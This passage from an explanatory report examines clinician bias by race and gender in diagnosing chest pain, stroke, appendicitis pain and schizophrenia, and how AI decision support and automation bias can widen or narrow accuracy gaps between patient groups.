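# Clinician bias in diagnosis by race and gender, and what happens when AI joins the decision

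## Bias, disparity and the points at which AI enters a clinical decision

Waiting times, tests, diagnoses and treatment differ by patients' race and gender. A *disparity* is any such difference, whatever its cause. *Clinician bias* is the part of a disparity that arises because a clinician judges or treats medically similar patients differently depending on their group. Bias is explicit when the clinician knowingly holds a view about the group, and implicit when an association shifts the clinician's judgement without the clinician noticing or endorsing it.

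Many of these decisions now involve *decision support*, software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a recommended action. The oldest kind follows fixed rules, such as a prescribing system that warns when two drugs interact. Risk scores combine several facts about a patient into one number, by adding up points or by running a statistical model built on earlier patients. Image and signal readers find patterns in scans, photographs or heart tracings. Language models, AI systems trained on text, take in a written case and answer in prose. All of them make errors, and the errors can affect one group of patients more than another. Whether the software widens or narrows the differences that clinicians already produce depends on where it enters the decision and how the clinician responds to it.

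### From triage to the written record

A woman of 58 walks into an emergency department with a tight feeling in her chest. Chest pain accounted for 4.9% of Australian emergency visits in 2022–23 (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*). Most causes are harmless, but a few kill within hours, so staff have to tell them apart quickly.

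At triage, a nurse sees the patient first and decides how urgently she needs attention. Australian guidance puts chest pain of likely cardiac origin in the second of five categories, with assessment to start within ten minutes. The nurse has little to go on beyond the complaint, the vital signs and how the patient looks. AI can already inform this decision. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes a system that nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting in 2025. It reads the vital signs from the hospital's computers, analyses the complaint and recommends an urgency level to the nurse. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) reports early real-world use of language models for decision support in emergency departments. A patient given too low an urgency level can wait much longer to be seen. *Racial Disparities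 in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* (Awad, Raju and colleagues, 2026) found that patients at the third urgency level at a Utah hospital waited nearly five times as long for a clinician as those at the second.

The clinician next takes a history, asking what the pain is like, when it began, where it spreads, what brings it on or relieves it, and what other symptoms came with it. Choosing the questions and interpreting the answers both take judgement. The US *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) discourages the word "atypical", because clinicians have come to use it to mean that the heart is not the cause. They have applied it particularly to women, though the evidence that women have chest pain less often is mixed. Gulati and colleagues conclude that among patients who turn out to have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart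 attack or the unstable angina that can precede one), chest pain is as common in women as in men. *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* summarises a meta-analysis of over a million patients that put women's odds of chest pain at 0.67 times men's. These findings are closer than they look, because if 90% of men report chest pain, an odds ratio of 0.67 means that about 86% of women do. Both sources report that women more often have nausea or breathlessness as well, which a hurried history can miss. A language model that works from the written history lacks whatever the clinician left out.

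AI can next enter the decision when test results are interpreted. Gulati and colleagues recommend an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of arrival. Clinicians usually look for a raised segment in the tracing as a sign of a blocked coronary artery, but many blocked arteries do not produce it. AI tools can analyze the tracing for subtler patterns. A blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the laboratory compares the result with a threshold. Risk models can replace this single threshold with a probability. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Marchetta, Granata and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines troponin with age, sex, ECG findings and kidney function. It placed 61% of patients in a low-probability group on arrival, compared with 27% using fixed thresholds.

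The clinician now combines the findings into a diagnosis and chooses a treatment: discharge, admission, drugs, or angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries that can lead directly to a stent. AI can suggest the diagnosis, measure the narrowing in the artery or estimate the risk of bleeding. Marchetta and colleagues found limited evidence that such risk estimates improve treatment or outcomes.

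Last, someone records the visit. The next clinician reads the record, and developers may use its diagnosis as a *label*, the answer a model is trained to predict. If the doctor sent our patient home with a diagnosis of "anxiety" when she was having a heart attack, the training data would wrongly list her as a woman with chest pain and a healthy heart. Labels can be misleading even when nobody has missed the disease. In a Swedish study by Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, 43% of the patients with a blocked artery left hospital with the diagnosis code that conventionally indicates one, and 44% with the code for the less urgent kind of heart attack.

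### Four explanations for one lower rate

Suppose a hospital's records show that women with chest pain get fewer cardiac tests than men. This difference is a disparity, and clinician bias is one of at least four possible explanations for it.

A disparity may arise because women are less likely to have the disease. Stewart and colleagues followed 64,404 adults with chest pain in Western Australia. Nurses put women in the most urgent category less often than men, even after the researchers matched patients by age and medical history. But 9.2% of the men and 4.4% of the women had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days, and men also had worse outcomes within the second category, which included most patients. If nurses had held women to a stricter standard, we would expect the women in a given category to be sicker than the men. Among matched patients who had a bad outcome, triage did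 not differ significantly by sex.

This weakens the case for bias but doesn't settle the question. That last comparison included 1,213 women and 1,213 men, but only 44 of the women and 28 of the men had gone into the less urgent categories, too few to rule out a modest difference. The outcome also relied partly on hospital diagnoses, so if doctors missed a woman's heart attack, it would not count unless she died or came back.

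Poorer access to care could also explain a disparity. In Utah, Awad and colleagues found that Hispanic patients with confirmed cardiac chest pain waited 18.2 minutes for a clinician, compared with 14.9 for White patients, after adjustment for triage level, vital signs and other factors. They had no data on language, insurance or income. A patient who needs an interpreter may have to wait for one, and that delay would appear in the records as a difference by ethnicity even if the clinician was not biased.

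The test itself may also be at fault. The upper limit of normal for troponin is about twice as high in men as in women, so a single threshold could miss heart attacks in women. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, re-examined 1,126 patients in Edinburgh whose doctors had relied on an older test with a single cut-off. A more sensitive test with a separate cut-off for each sex raised the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack from 11% to 22%, and of men from 19% to 21%. Doctors had sent only one of the 56 women identified solely by the new method for angiography. Their decisions need not reflect prejudice, because they were acting on a negative test result.

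Researchers disagree about how much of this the cut-off explains. The women's figure had already reached 16% with the sensitive test and a single lower cut-off, and the cardiologists who decided which patients had had a heart attack used the thresholds under study. In *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, Bima (2025) found that a uniform limit on a sensitive test worked about equally well in both sexes. Separate limits changed the diagnosis of only 0.4% of patients and introduced a new disparity.

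Unequal judgement is the part of a disparity that disease, access and instruments cannot explain. There are signs of it. Gulati and colleagues report that Black patients with chest pain are less likely than others to get an ECG or a troponin test, and *The High‐Sensitivity HEART Pathway Safely Reduces Hospitalizations Regardless of Sex or Race* notes that emergency clinicians often estimate a lower risk for women and non-White patients. Among Edinburgh patients whose heart attack the older test had detected, 47% of women and 74% of men had angiography. The women were older, but the difference persisted when Shah and colleagues compared patients by age. Records rarely exclude every other cause, so researchers also run experiments that change only the patient's race or gender. Some comparisons find no meaningful disparity. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, which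 covered more than 30,000 visits in Jerusalem, found no difference large enough to matter to patients.

### What "race" and "sex" stand for in the data

Awad and colleagues took race and ethnicity from the hospital's electronic record, which placed each patient in one of six groups, including "other or unknown". A patient who is both Black and Hispanic therefore appears in only one group. The entry is a social category and may record the patient's own answer or a clerk's impression.

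Skin tone is a physical property that varies widely among people who share a racial category. Dermatology studies often grade it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and was originally meant to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. When AI reads an image, skin tone matters more directly than racial category. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* that melanoma is harder to identify in pictures of dark skin. A language model working from a written case instead receives words that state or suggest race, such as "Black", a name or the patient's neighbourhood.

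Sex and gender can likewise affect care in different ways. Hospital data usually have a single field for both, with the values male and female. Stewart and colleagues excluded 32 people outside those values from their comparison by sex. The troponin threshold relates to the body, but a triage nurse responds to the gender the patient appears to be. If a transgender woman has chest pain, the nurse may respond to her as a woman while the laboratory applies the threshold for the sex recorded in her file. Ueda and colleagues add that models built only on male and female categories can continue to miss illness in people whom those categories describe poorly. So a study that finds no difference by recorded race has not tested skin tone, and one that changes "he" to "she" in a written case has tested how the reader responds to gender but not the effect of physical differences.

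### Wrong in which direction

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test or clinician correctly identifies. The remaining cases are *missed diagnoses*. *Over-diagnosis* here means telling people they have a disease when they do not. Cancer researchers use the word for diagnosing real disease that would never have caused harm.

Lindow and colleagues ran an AI reader called Queen of Hearts on the ECGs of 24,511 Swedish patients with chest pain, of whom 467 had a blocked artery. The software found 243 of them, a sensitivity of 52%, compared with 23% for the conventional criteria. Of its 237 false alarms, 133 were in patients having another kind of heart attack.

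The software made 461 errors, while a rule that answers "no blockage" for every patient would make 467. Both are right 98.1% of the time, but the rule never detects a blockage. Marchetta and colleagues warn that where disease is uncommon, accuracy means little unless sensitivity is reported with it. The same applies to comparisons between groups. For example, 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women might be having heart attacks. If clinicians' only errors are ten false alarms among the men and ten missed heart attacks among the women, they are 90% accurate for both groups but miss half of the women's heart attacks.

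### Following the machine, or ignoring it

Software can introduce a new source of error into a clinician's decision: *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead a clinician to act on the machine's wrong advice (a *commission error*) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an *omission error*).

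*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the hypothetical example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain and then, following the guideline, consults the department's AI system. She makes a commission error if the system wrongly reports a heart attack and she starts treatment against her own findings, and an omission error if the system misses a real one and she sends the patient home. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure, all common in emergency departments, make automation bias more likely. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the system reports a normal case. Simple software can also cause automation bias. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect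 ones raised them by 86.6%.

Clinicians can also give AI output too little weight. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which software monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a probable cardiac arrest. The software was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer cases. Yet dispatchers who received alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts.

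Clinicians show *selective adherence* when they follow the same advice from software more readily for one patient group than for another. This can produce a difference between groups even if the software is equally accurate for all of them.

### When the gap grows

The *accuracy gap* is the difference between two patient groups in how often the decision is correct. *Compounding* means that this gap is larger when clinicians use AI than when the same clinicians decide alone. The invented figures below give the number of correct decisions for 100 patients in each group.

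| | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 80 | 76 | 78% | 4 points |
| AI helps both groups, A more | 92 | 80 | 86% | 12 points |
| AI helps A and harms B | 92 | 72 | 82% | 20 points |
| AI helps both groups equally | 88 | 84 | 86% | 4 points |
| AI helps both groups, B more | 84 | 84 | 84% | none |
| AI harms A only | 76 | 76 | 76% | none |

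In the second and third rows, overall accuracy rises while the gap grows, so a hospital that tracked only the average would record both as successes. But group B gains four correct decisions in one row and loses four in the other. Both cases count as compounding, and the hospital could not distinguish them by the gap alone.

AI can also leave the gap unchanged or narrow it. The last row shows that a gap can close because the better-served group is now served worse. If the clinicians had started out equally accurate for both groups, a tool that helped group A more would have created a gap. The definition counts that as compounding too, even though the clinicians' bias would have played no part in it.

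## What patient records show about diagnosis and treatment by race and gender

Most evidence on how clinicians decide without AI comes from hospital records, which cover millions of patients and decisions that had real consequences. A typical study takes people who turned out to have the same disease and looks back at how clinicians first diagnosed or treated them. Researchers can fairly easily find a difference between groups this way, but it is much harder to work out how much of it the clinicians caused. Some well-known results have shrunk when other researchers tried to do so.

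### Strokes and heart attacks that clinicians first missed

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, examined 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. They counted a probable missed stroke if, in the 30 days before admission, the patient had gone home from an emergency visit where staff attributed the symptoms to a harmless headache or dizziness. They found 2,243 such cases, or 1.2% of admissions. A broader count of every earlier visit that ended in a diagnosis other than stroke or a related condition came to 12.7%.

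The timing suggests that most of these patients' symptoms were related to the stroke, though some patients may have had an ordinary headache and then a stroke by coincidence. Visits for headache and dizziness clustered in the few days before the stroke admission, while visits for back or abdominal pain, which are rarely related to stroke, were spread evenly over the 30 days.

After adjustment for age, insurance, other illnesses and type of hospital, men's odds of a probable missed stroke were 25% lower than women's. Compared with White patients, the odds were 18% higher for Black patients, 29% higher for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 30% higher for Hispanic patients. Such misses are rare, so the absolute differences are small. If clinicians missed 10 strokes per thousand in men, they would miss about 13 per thousand in women. Age made a much larger difference, with a rate of 4%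 in stroke patients under 45 and 0.6% in those 75 and over. The odds were 45% higher at non-teaching hospitals, a larger increase than for any of the racial or ethnic groups.

Newman-Toker and colleagues offer two explanations for the sex difference. Women's strokes may more often lack the classic signs, such as weakness down one side, so a clinician who judges everyone by those signs would miss more of them. Women also have more harmless headaches and dizzy spells than men, so clinicians may have learned to worry less about a woman's headache. This second habit is hard to classify because it rests on a real difference in how common harmless headaches are, yet it means a woman who is having a stroke gets less attention than a man with the same symptom. The researchers call the causes of the racial differences unclear, but point to some evidence that Hispanic patients get less thorough tests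 for stroke.

Heart attacks are the other well-studied case. *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale and Hall, 2018) compared the first and final diagnoses of 564,412 heart attack patients at all 243 acute hospitals in England and Wales. The two diagnoses differed for 29.9% of patients. Newspapers reported that women were 50% more likely than men to get the wrong first diagnosis. The British Heart Foundation, which part-funded the study, gives the underlying figures in *Women are 50% more likely than men to be given incorrect diagnosis*. Women's chance of a wrong first diagnosis was 59% higher than men's for heart attacks with a complete blockage and 41% higher for the more common kind with a partial blockage. The combined 50% figure came from an unpublished analysis.

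GetDoc's *One in three heart attack cases 'misdiagnosed'* indicates that these percentages compare odds, which makes a difference look larger than it is when the event is common. If 27% of men had a wrong first diagnosis, odds 1.5 times as high would mean that about 36% of women did. The women's rate would be about a third higher than the men's rather than 50% higher, which is still a large gap.

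The wrong first diagnoses also varied in seriousness. Among patients with a partial blockage, 14% were first diagnosed with the other type of heart attack, so staff already knew they were treating a heart attack. Another 16% were first diagnosed with "chest pain of uncertain cause", and Wu and colleagues found that these patients did not die significantly sooner than those diagnosed correctly from the start. The 18% whose first diagnosis was something else did die sooner, with a time to death 14% shorter after adjustment. Fewer than a quarter of this last group had an ECG before reaching hospital, and only about half received aspirin on arrival. Not every changed diagnosis is an error, because symptoms and test results can develop after the patient arrives. The study also excluded patients who died in hospital, so its results omit any diagnostic errors that led to those deaths.

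The data do not show why women fared worse. Chris Gale, one of the researchers, blamed a widespread stereotype of the heart attack patient as an overweight, middle-aged man who smokes. The British Heart Foundation pointed instead to the Edinburgh research on troponin cut-offs. Clinician bias and a faulty test could both have affected diagnoses in the same hospital, and their effects cannot be separated using only a record of the first and final diagnosis.

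A third explanation, that women's symptoms are atypical, now has less support. Amy Ferry and colleagues studied 1,941 patients with suspected heart attacks and found that typical symptoms were more common in women than in men and were a better predictor of heart attack in women (HealthDay, 2019).

The size of the gap varies between studies. Pharmacy Times' *Heart Attacks Misdiagnosed More Often in Women Than Men* reports that staff at a Barcelona hospital with a dedicated chest pain unit misdiagnosed 5% of acute coronary syndromes in women and 3% in men. More of the women had waited at least twelve hours before coming in (41% against 37%). *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* (Harris, Desai and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older study by Pope and colleagues, which found that emergency departments mistakenly sent home about 2% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. The odds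 of being mistakenly sent home were 2.2 times as high for non-White patients and 6.7 times as high for women under 55, though the true figure for these women could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.4 and 32.5.

### Older at diagnosis

In *Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women*, Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues (2019) used 21 years of hospital records from Denmark's national patient register, covering the whole population of 6.9 million people. For more than 960 of 1,369 diagnoses, men and women differed in their average age when a hospital first recorded the diagnosis. Women were older in most cases, with cancers among the exceptions.

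The register gives the date of diagnosis, not the date when the disease began, so it cannot show whether doctors take longer to recognise illness in women. Later diagnoses could also occur because women live longer than men, so more of them reach the ages at which many diseases appear, and because some diseases start later in women. To measure delay, a study needs an earlier starting point, such as the first visit with symptoms. The US stroke study used emergency visits as its starting point.

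The order of diagnoses gives a better hint of diagnostic bias. Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, can cause abscesses near the rectum. Among Danish patients with both conditions, the abscess was diagnosed first in 56% of men and 44% of women. This may mean that Crohn's disease more often went unnoticed in men until it caused a complication. Hospitals tended to record episodes of rapid heartbeat before narrowed heart arteries in women, and after them in men. Westergaard and colleagues say such reversals may reflect biology or diagnostic bias. They also cite earlier evidence that doctors under-diagnose osteoporosis in men and chronic obstructive lung disease in women, so the disadvantage does not always fall on women.

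### Pain relief for the same disease

In *Racial Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Appendicitis in Emergency Departments*, Goyal, Kuppermann and colleagues (2015) studied only children diagnosed with appendicitis, which is painful and needs urgent surgical attention whoever has it. Children come to emergency departments with stomach pain from many causes, and families without a regular doctor may bring them in with milder complaints. If the researchers had compared all these children, a difference in pain relief might only have shown that some groups were less ill on average.

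Goyal and colleagues used a national survey of US emergency visits from 2003 to 2010. Staff gave opioids to 43.1% of White children and 20.7% of Black children. After adjustment for pain score, urgency level, insurance, age and other factors, Black children's odds of receiving an opioid were a fifth of White children's. Among children in severe pain, an estimated 58.3% of White children and 24.5% of Black children received opioids. Almost the same share of each group received some kind of pain relief (57.0% of White children and 54.8% of Black children), but Black children more often got only milder drugs, such as ibuprofen. Goyal and colleagues suggest that clinicians recognised pain equally well in both groups but required more of it before giving Black children opioids.

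The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 8.8% of the visits were by Black patients, and the plausible range for the adjusted odds ratio is 0.06 to 0.8, which means Black children may have almost never received opioids or may have received them only modestly less often. Some families may have declined the drugs. A similar study using the same survey found no racial difference in pain relief among children with broken limbs. If clinicians were simply reluctant to give Black children opioids, the same pattern should have appeared there, and the researchers could not explain why it did not.

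Other records suggest that Black children are also treated at a later stage of appendicitis. *Health Outcomes in US Children with Abdominal Pain at Major Emergency Departments* covered 43 children's hospitals and found that Black children had 1.42 times the odds of a burst appendix and were less likely to have scans. The longer an appendix goes untreated, the more likely it is to burst, but some of the delay can happen at home. Children from low-income families also had raised odds, and the combined effect of race and income was larger than either alone.

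### Schizophrenia and the blinded second opinion

Psychiatry has no blood test or scan that can show whether a diagnosis was right. US clinicians diagnose schizophrenia much more often in Black patients than in White patients. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) combined the available studies in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*. *The weaponization of medicine* reports that they found Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as White people to receive the diagnosis. A later meta-analysis, *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, found an odds ratio of 2.07.

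Clinicians may be mistaking mood disorders for schizophrenia in Black patients. Severe depression and bipolar disorder can also cause hallucinations and delusions, but they are usually treated differently. Researchers can test for this error by having other experts assess the same patients without knowing their race.

Gara and colleagues (2012) studied patients at six US sites in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*. According to Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012), they recruited 241 Black, 220 White and 149 Latino patients, all with marked mood symptoms. Trained interviewers gave each patient a standard diagnostic interview, and the sites sent the transcripts and medical records to the University of Cincinnati. Editors there removed references to race and ethnicity before experts read the documents.

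The experts' ratings of mood symptoms did not differ significantly between Black and White patients. UT Austin's *Balancing the Art and Science of Psychiatric Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians who knew the patients' race had nevertheless diagnosed schizophrenia more often in the Black patients. Psychiatric News' *Race Affects Diagnosis of Schizophrenia* (2012) gives the odds ratio as 2.7. If the Black patients had equally strong signs of a mood disorder, their clinicians seem to have given those signs less weight.

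A blinded second opinion comes closer to isolating the clinician's judgement than any statistical adjustment, but it relies on a transcript of an interview that wasn't blinded. The interviewer may have pressed some patients harder than others about suspicious thoughts, and deleting the word "Black" from the transcript doesn't correct for questions that were never asked. The groups had similar mood symptoms, but they could still have differed in their psychotic symptoms.

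Olbert and colleagues found that the gap was not significantly narrower in studies that used structured interviews, although their data could not rule out a small effect. These interviews use a fixed list of questions, so they should narrow the gap if careless questioning causes it. But clinicians still have to interpret the answers. According to UT Austin, patients who have faced discrimination may be reasonably wary of strangers and institutions, and a clinician can mistake this wariness for paranoia.

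Some of the difference in diagnosis may reflect a real difference in illness. Gara and colleagues wrote that the high rates in clinics contradicted surveys of the general population. But in a more recent study, which Mark Olfson described to Psychiatric Times (2026), clinicians interviewed a nationally representative sample of US households and found a higher prevalence of schizophrenia and related disorders among Black and multiracial adults than among White adults. The researchers connected this difference to social inequality and structural racism. Over-diagnosis in clinics cannot explain the result, because the study did not depend on who had sought care or what a clinic had written down. However, the interviewers could see whom they were interviewing, so the misreading that UT Austin describes could have affected them too. Misdiagnosis and a real difference in illness probably both contribute,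 but nobody has measured well how much each does.

### What adjustment removes

Blinded reassessment is expensive, so most record studies rely on statistical adjustment, in effect comparing patients with the same recorded age, illnesses and severity. Adjustment can change the conclusion. *Sex Differences in the In-Hospital Mortality of Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* covered 13,270 heart attack patients at 36 German hospitals from 2019 to 2023. Of the women, 8.5% died in hospital, compared with 7.1% of the men. But the women were almost seven years older on average, and after adjustment their odds of dying were 0.89 times the men's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

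Age complicates the British findings on treatment in the same way. *Sex differences in quality indicator attainment for myocardial infarction* examined 691,290 heart attack admissions in England and Wales and found that women received 13 of 16 recommended elements of care less often than men. The gap was widest for timely angiography after a partial blockage, which 24.2% of women and 36.7% of men received. The typical woman in the study was 77 and the typical man 67, and doctors may have good reasons to avoid an invasive procedure in a frail patient. Age is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the angiography gap in Edinburgh persisted when researchers compared patients of similar age.

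The British researchers also estimated that equal care would have prevented 8,243 deaths among women over about ten years. That estimate depends on how much the missing care contributed to the women's higher mortality. The researchers think missing care explains much of the gap but not all of it, according to the University of Leeds' *Estimated 8000 women die due to unequal heart attack care*. They say other possible causes include age, other illnesses, biology and delays in seeking help.

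The specialty of the doctor in charge may also affect treatment. *Sex-based analysis of NSTEMI processes of care and outcomes by hospital* found that 44% of women with a partial blockage were admitted under a cardiologist, compared with 52% of men, although more of the women had high risk scores. Adjusting for the doctor's specialty would therefore remove part of the difference in treatment. That adjustment is reasonable if fewer women were admitted under a cardiologist because hospitals sent older patients with several illnesses to general wards, but it hides bias if the reason was that staff were slower to suspect a heart problem in women.

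Adjusting for triage level raises the same problem. The Utah study of waiting times compared patients with the same urgency level. If a nurse had given a Hispanic patient too low a level because of ethnicity, the adjusted figure would not have included the resulting extra wait. Goyal and colleagues also adjusted for urgency and pain score, but neither differed by race in their sample, so the adjustment probably hid little. Faulty measurements can also distort the record. Pulse oximeters, for instance, can overstate the blood oxygen of patients with dark skin, which makes those patients look less ill than they were.

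Lu (2024) found that women with heart attacks had fewer cardiac procedures than men in every country in the comparison, while differences in mortality were mixed. One country's insurance rules cannot explain a gap in procedures that appears in all of them. Biology, the timing of women's decisions to seek care, and a bias shared by clinicians in many countries could all still explain it.

### Following the patients nobody tested

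Another way to judge a decision is to see what happened to the patient afterwards. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, did this for emergency doctors deciding whether to test patients for a blocked heart artery. They trained a model on past visits to predict, from the information available at the time, whether a test would find a blockage that needed treatment. They then looked for cases where the doctors' decisions differed from the model's predictions.

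When a doctor and the model disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right, because the doctor has seen the patient and may have noticed something reassuring that never reached the record. Untested patients also have no test result to settle the question. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked whether untested patients later had heart problems or died. Those the model had rated high-risk often did, so the doctors had not been relying on better information. Doctors were also testing many low-risk patients who gained nothing from it.

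The researchers confirmed this by comparing shifts. Some teams test more readily than others, and patients do not choose which team is on duty when they fall ill, so the difference in care came from the staff rota rather than from the patients. This is one of the few ways to approximate an experiment using patient records. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better afterwards.

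The study was about medical error in general, but its method can also test for bias, much as the Western Australian study compared men's and women's outcomes within triage categories. But comparing averages can mislead. Suppose doctors test everyone whose risk is above 5%, and most untested men have a risk of about 4% and most untested women about 1%. Heart attacks will then be about four times as common among the untested men, even though the doctors applied the same rule to everyone. Doctors could also require a higher risk before testing women, and the averages could look the same.

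This is another reason to be cautious about the Western Australian result. The informative patients are those close to the cut-off for testing, whom one team would test and another would not. Comparing shifts helps identify them.

### Newborn deaths and one missing variable

Researchers have also compared patients of the same race who had doctors of different races. If Black patients do better with Black doctors, and how ill the patients are is unrelated to their doctors' race, then something about the doctor must explain the difference.

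*Physician–patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns* (Greenwood, Hardeman and colleagues, 2020) examined 1.8 million births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. The researchers identified the doctors' race from photographs and adjusted for the 65 most common medical conditions among the babies. Black newborns died more often than White newborns, but the excess was about half as large when the doctor in charge was Black. The finding became widely known as evidence that patients benefit from a doctor of their own race.

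Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, reanalyzed the same births and found that the list of 65 conditions omitted very low birth weight (below 1,500 grams), one of the strongest predictors of a newborn's death. The coding system splits this condition among many codes, and each code was too rare to make the list. Black babies this small were also more likely than other Black babies to have a White doctor. Adding very low birth weight to the analysis substantially shrank the apparent benefit of a Black doctor, which in many versions was no longer statistically significant.

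A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20% of very small babies die and 0.2% of all others, regardless of who treats them. White doctors and Black doctors each treat 10,000 Black newborns, but 300 of the White doctors' patients are very small, compared with 150 of the Black doctors' patients. About 79 babies die under White doctors and 50 under Black doctors. The death rate is over 50% higher for the White doctors, even though all the doctors in the example are equally good.

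A baby's birth weight is settled before the newborn's doctor takes over, so adjusting for it does not remove the effect of that doctor's bias, whereas adjusting for triage could. The correction therefore seems right, and the original result is poor evidence that the doctor's race affects survival. Black newborns in these records still died more often than White ones. Part of the cause must be whatever makes more Black babies dangerously small, which may include the care their mothers receive during pregnancy. The reanalysis also does not show that doctors treat all newborns alike, because Black and White doctors could share the same bias.

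### How the notes describe patients

A clinician's notes contain opinions of the patient as well as medical facts. In *Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022), Sun, Oliwa and colleagues searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at an academic medical centre in Chicago for words such as "agitated" and "noncompliant". They used machine learning to separate negative uses from harmless ones. After adjustment for social and health characteristics, Black patients had 2.54 times White patients' odds of having at least one negative description in their notes.

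The researchers could not observe how the patients had behaved, so some of the difference may reflect real events that clinicians reported accurately. But the choice of words still conveys a judgement. If a man stops taking his tablets because he can't afford them, "noncompliant" is literally true, but it blames him and leaves out the price. The next clinician may read the word before meeting him and be less likely to believe what he says about his pain. Developers also use such notes to train AI models.

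This also affects the other record studies. Their pain scores, symptoms and urgency levels were recorded by someone who saw the patient, so a biased clinician can alter both the decision and the evidence used to judge it. The studies also leave out missed diagnoses that were never discovered. For example, the US stroke study would not count a woman who was diagnosed with a headache, went home and died there of a stroke.

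Patient records can show that groups of patients received different diagnoses or treatment, how large the difference was in ordinary practice, and whether it persists among patients whose recorded details are similar. They cannot show what the same clinician would have done if the same patient had been White, or a man.

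## Experiments that change only the patient's race or gender

Researchers can better estimate what the same clinician would have done for a different patient by using a *vignette*, a made-up case presented in writing or on film. They prepare two versions that differ only in the patient's race or gender and randomly assign each clinician to see one.

Suppose 400 doctors read the same case of a man with severe back pain, except that a randomly chosen half read that he is White and the other half that he is Black. The doctors vary in training, experience and opinions, but random assignment should make the two groups about equally willing to prescribe opioids. The patient's age, illness and insurance are the same in both versions. If 60% of the doctors who read about a White patient prescribe an opioid and 45% of those who read about a Black patient do, the patient's race is very probably the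 reason, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

Each doctor sees only one version of the case, because a doctor who saw both would notice the repetition. The experiment therefore measures a difference between two groups of doctors and cannot identify which individuals were biased. Some researchers give every doctor two different cases, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient, and swap the patients' races for half of the doctors. This provides more information per doctor but makes it easier for the doctors to guess what the study is about.

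Random assignment can show that a patient's race or gender changed the decision, but the change was not necessarily a mistake. Among the Western Australian patients with chest pain, men were about twice as likely as women to have an acute coronary syndrome or die within 30 days. A doctor who hears the same story from a man and a woman may therefore be right to rate the woman's risk lower. The evidence of bias is stronger when the vignette has an agreed correct answer, or when doctors rate two patients' risk equally and still treat them differently.

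Vignettes also leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Doctors receive the patient's complete history, so they cannot ask one patient fewer questions than another. They have no queue of patients, no interpreter to wait for and no real patient who would be harmed by a wrong decision.

### Chest pain on film

In the best-known of these experiments, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999), 720 primary care doctors watched a filmed interview with a patient who had chest pain. They then said whether they would refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a specialist threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70). They wore identical gowns, read the same scripts and made the same hand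 movements. The researchers also varied the type of pain, the risk factors and the result of an exercise test, which made 144 versions, and each doctor saw one. The doctors knew that the study was about clinical decisions, but not that it was about race and sex.

The doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. The rates for White and Black patients were also 90.6% and 84.7%, respectively. Schulman and colleagues reported both differences as an odds ratio of 0.6, which many readers took to mean that doctors referred women and Black patients 40% less often.

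The odds of referral are the number of patients referred divided by the number not referred. For White patients that is 90.6 ÷ 9.4, or about 9.6, and for Black patients 84.7 ÷ 15.3, or about 5.5. The odds ratio is therefore 5.5 ÷ 9.6, or roughly 0.6. But the ratio of the referral rates is 84.7 ÷ 90.6, or 0.93, so doctors referred Black patients only about 7% less often. The two ratios would have been nearly equal if referral had been rare. With referral rates of 1% and 0.6%, for example, the odds ratio would also be about 0.6, and Black patients would have been referred 40% less often.

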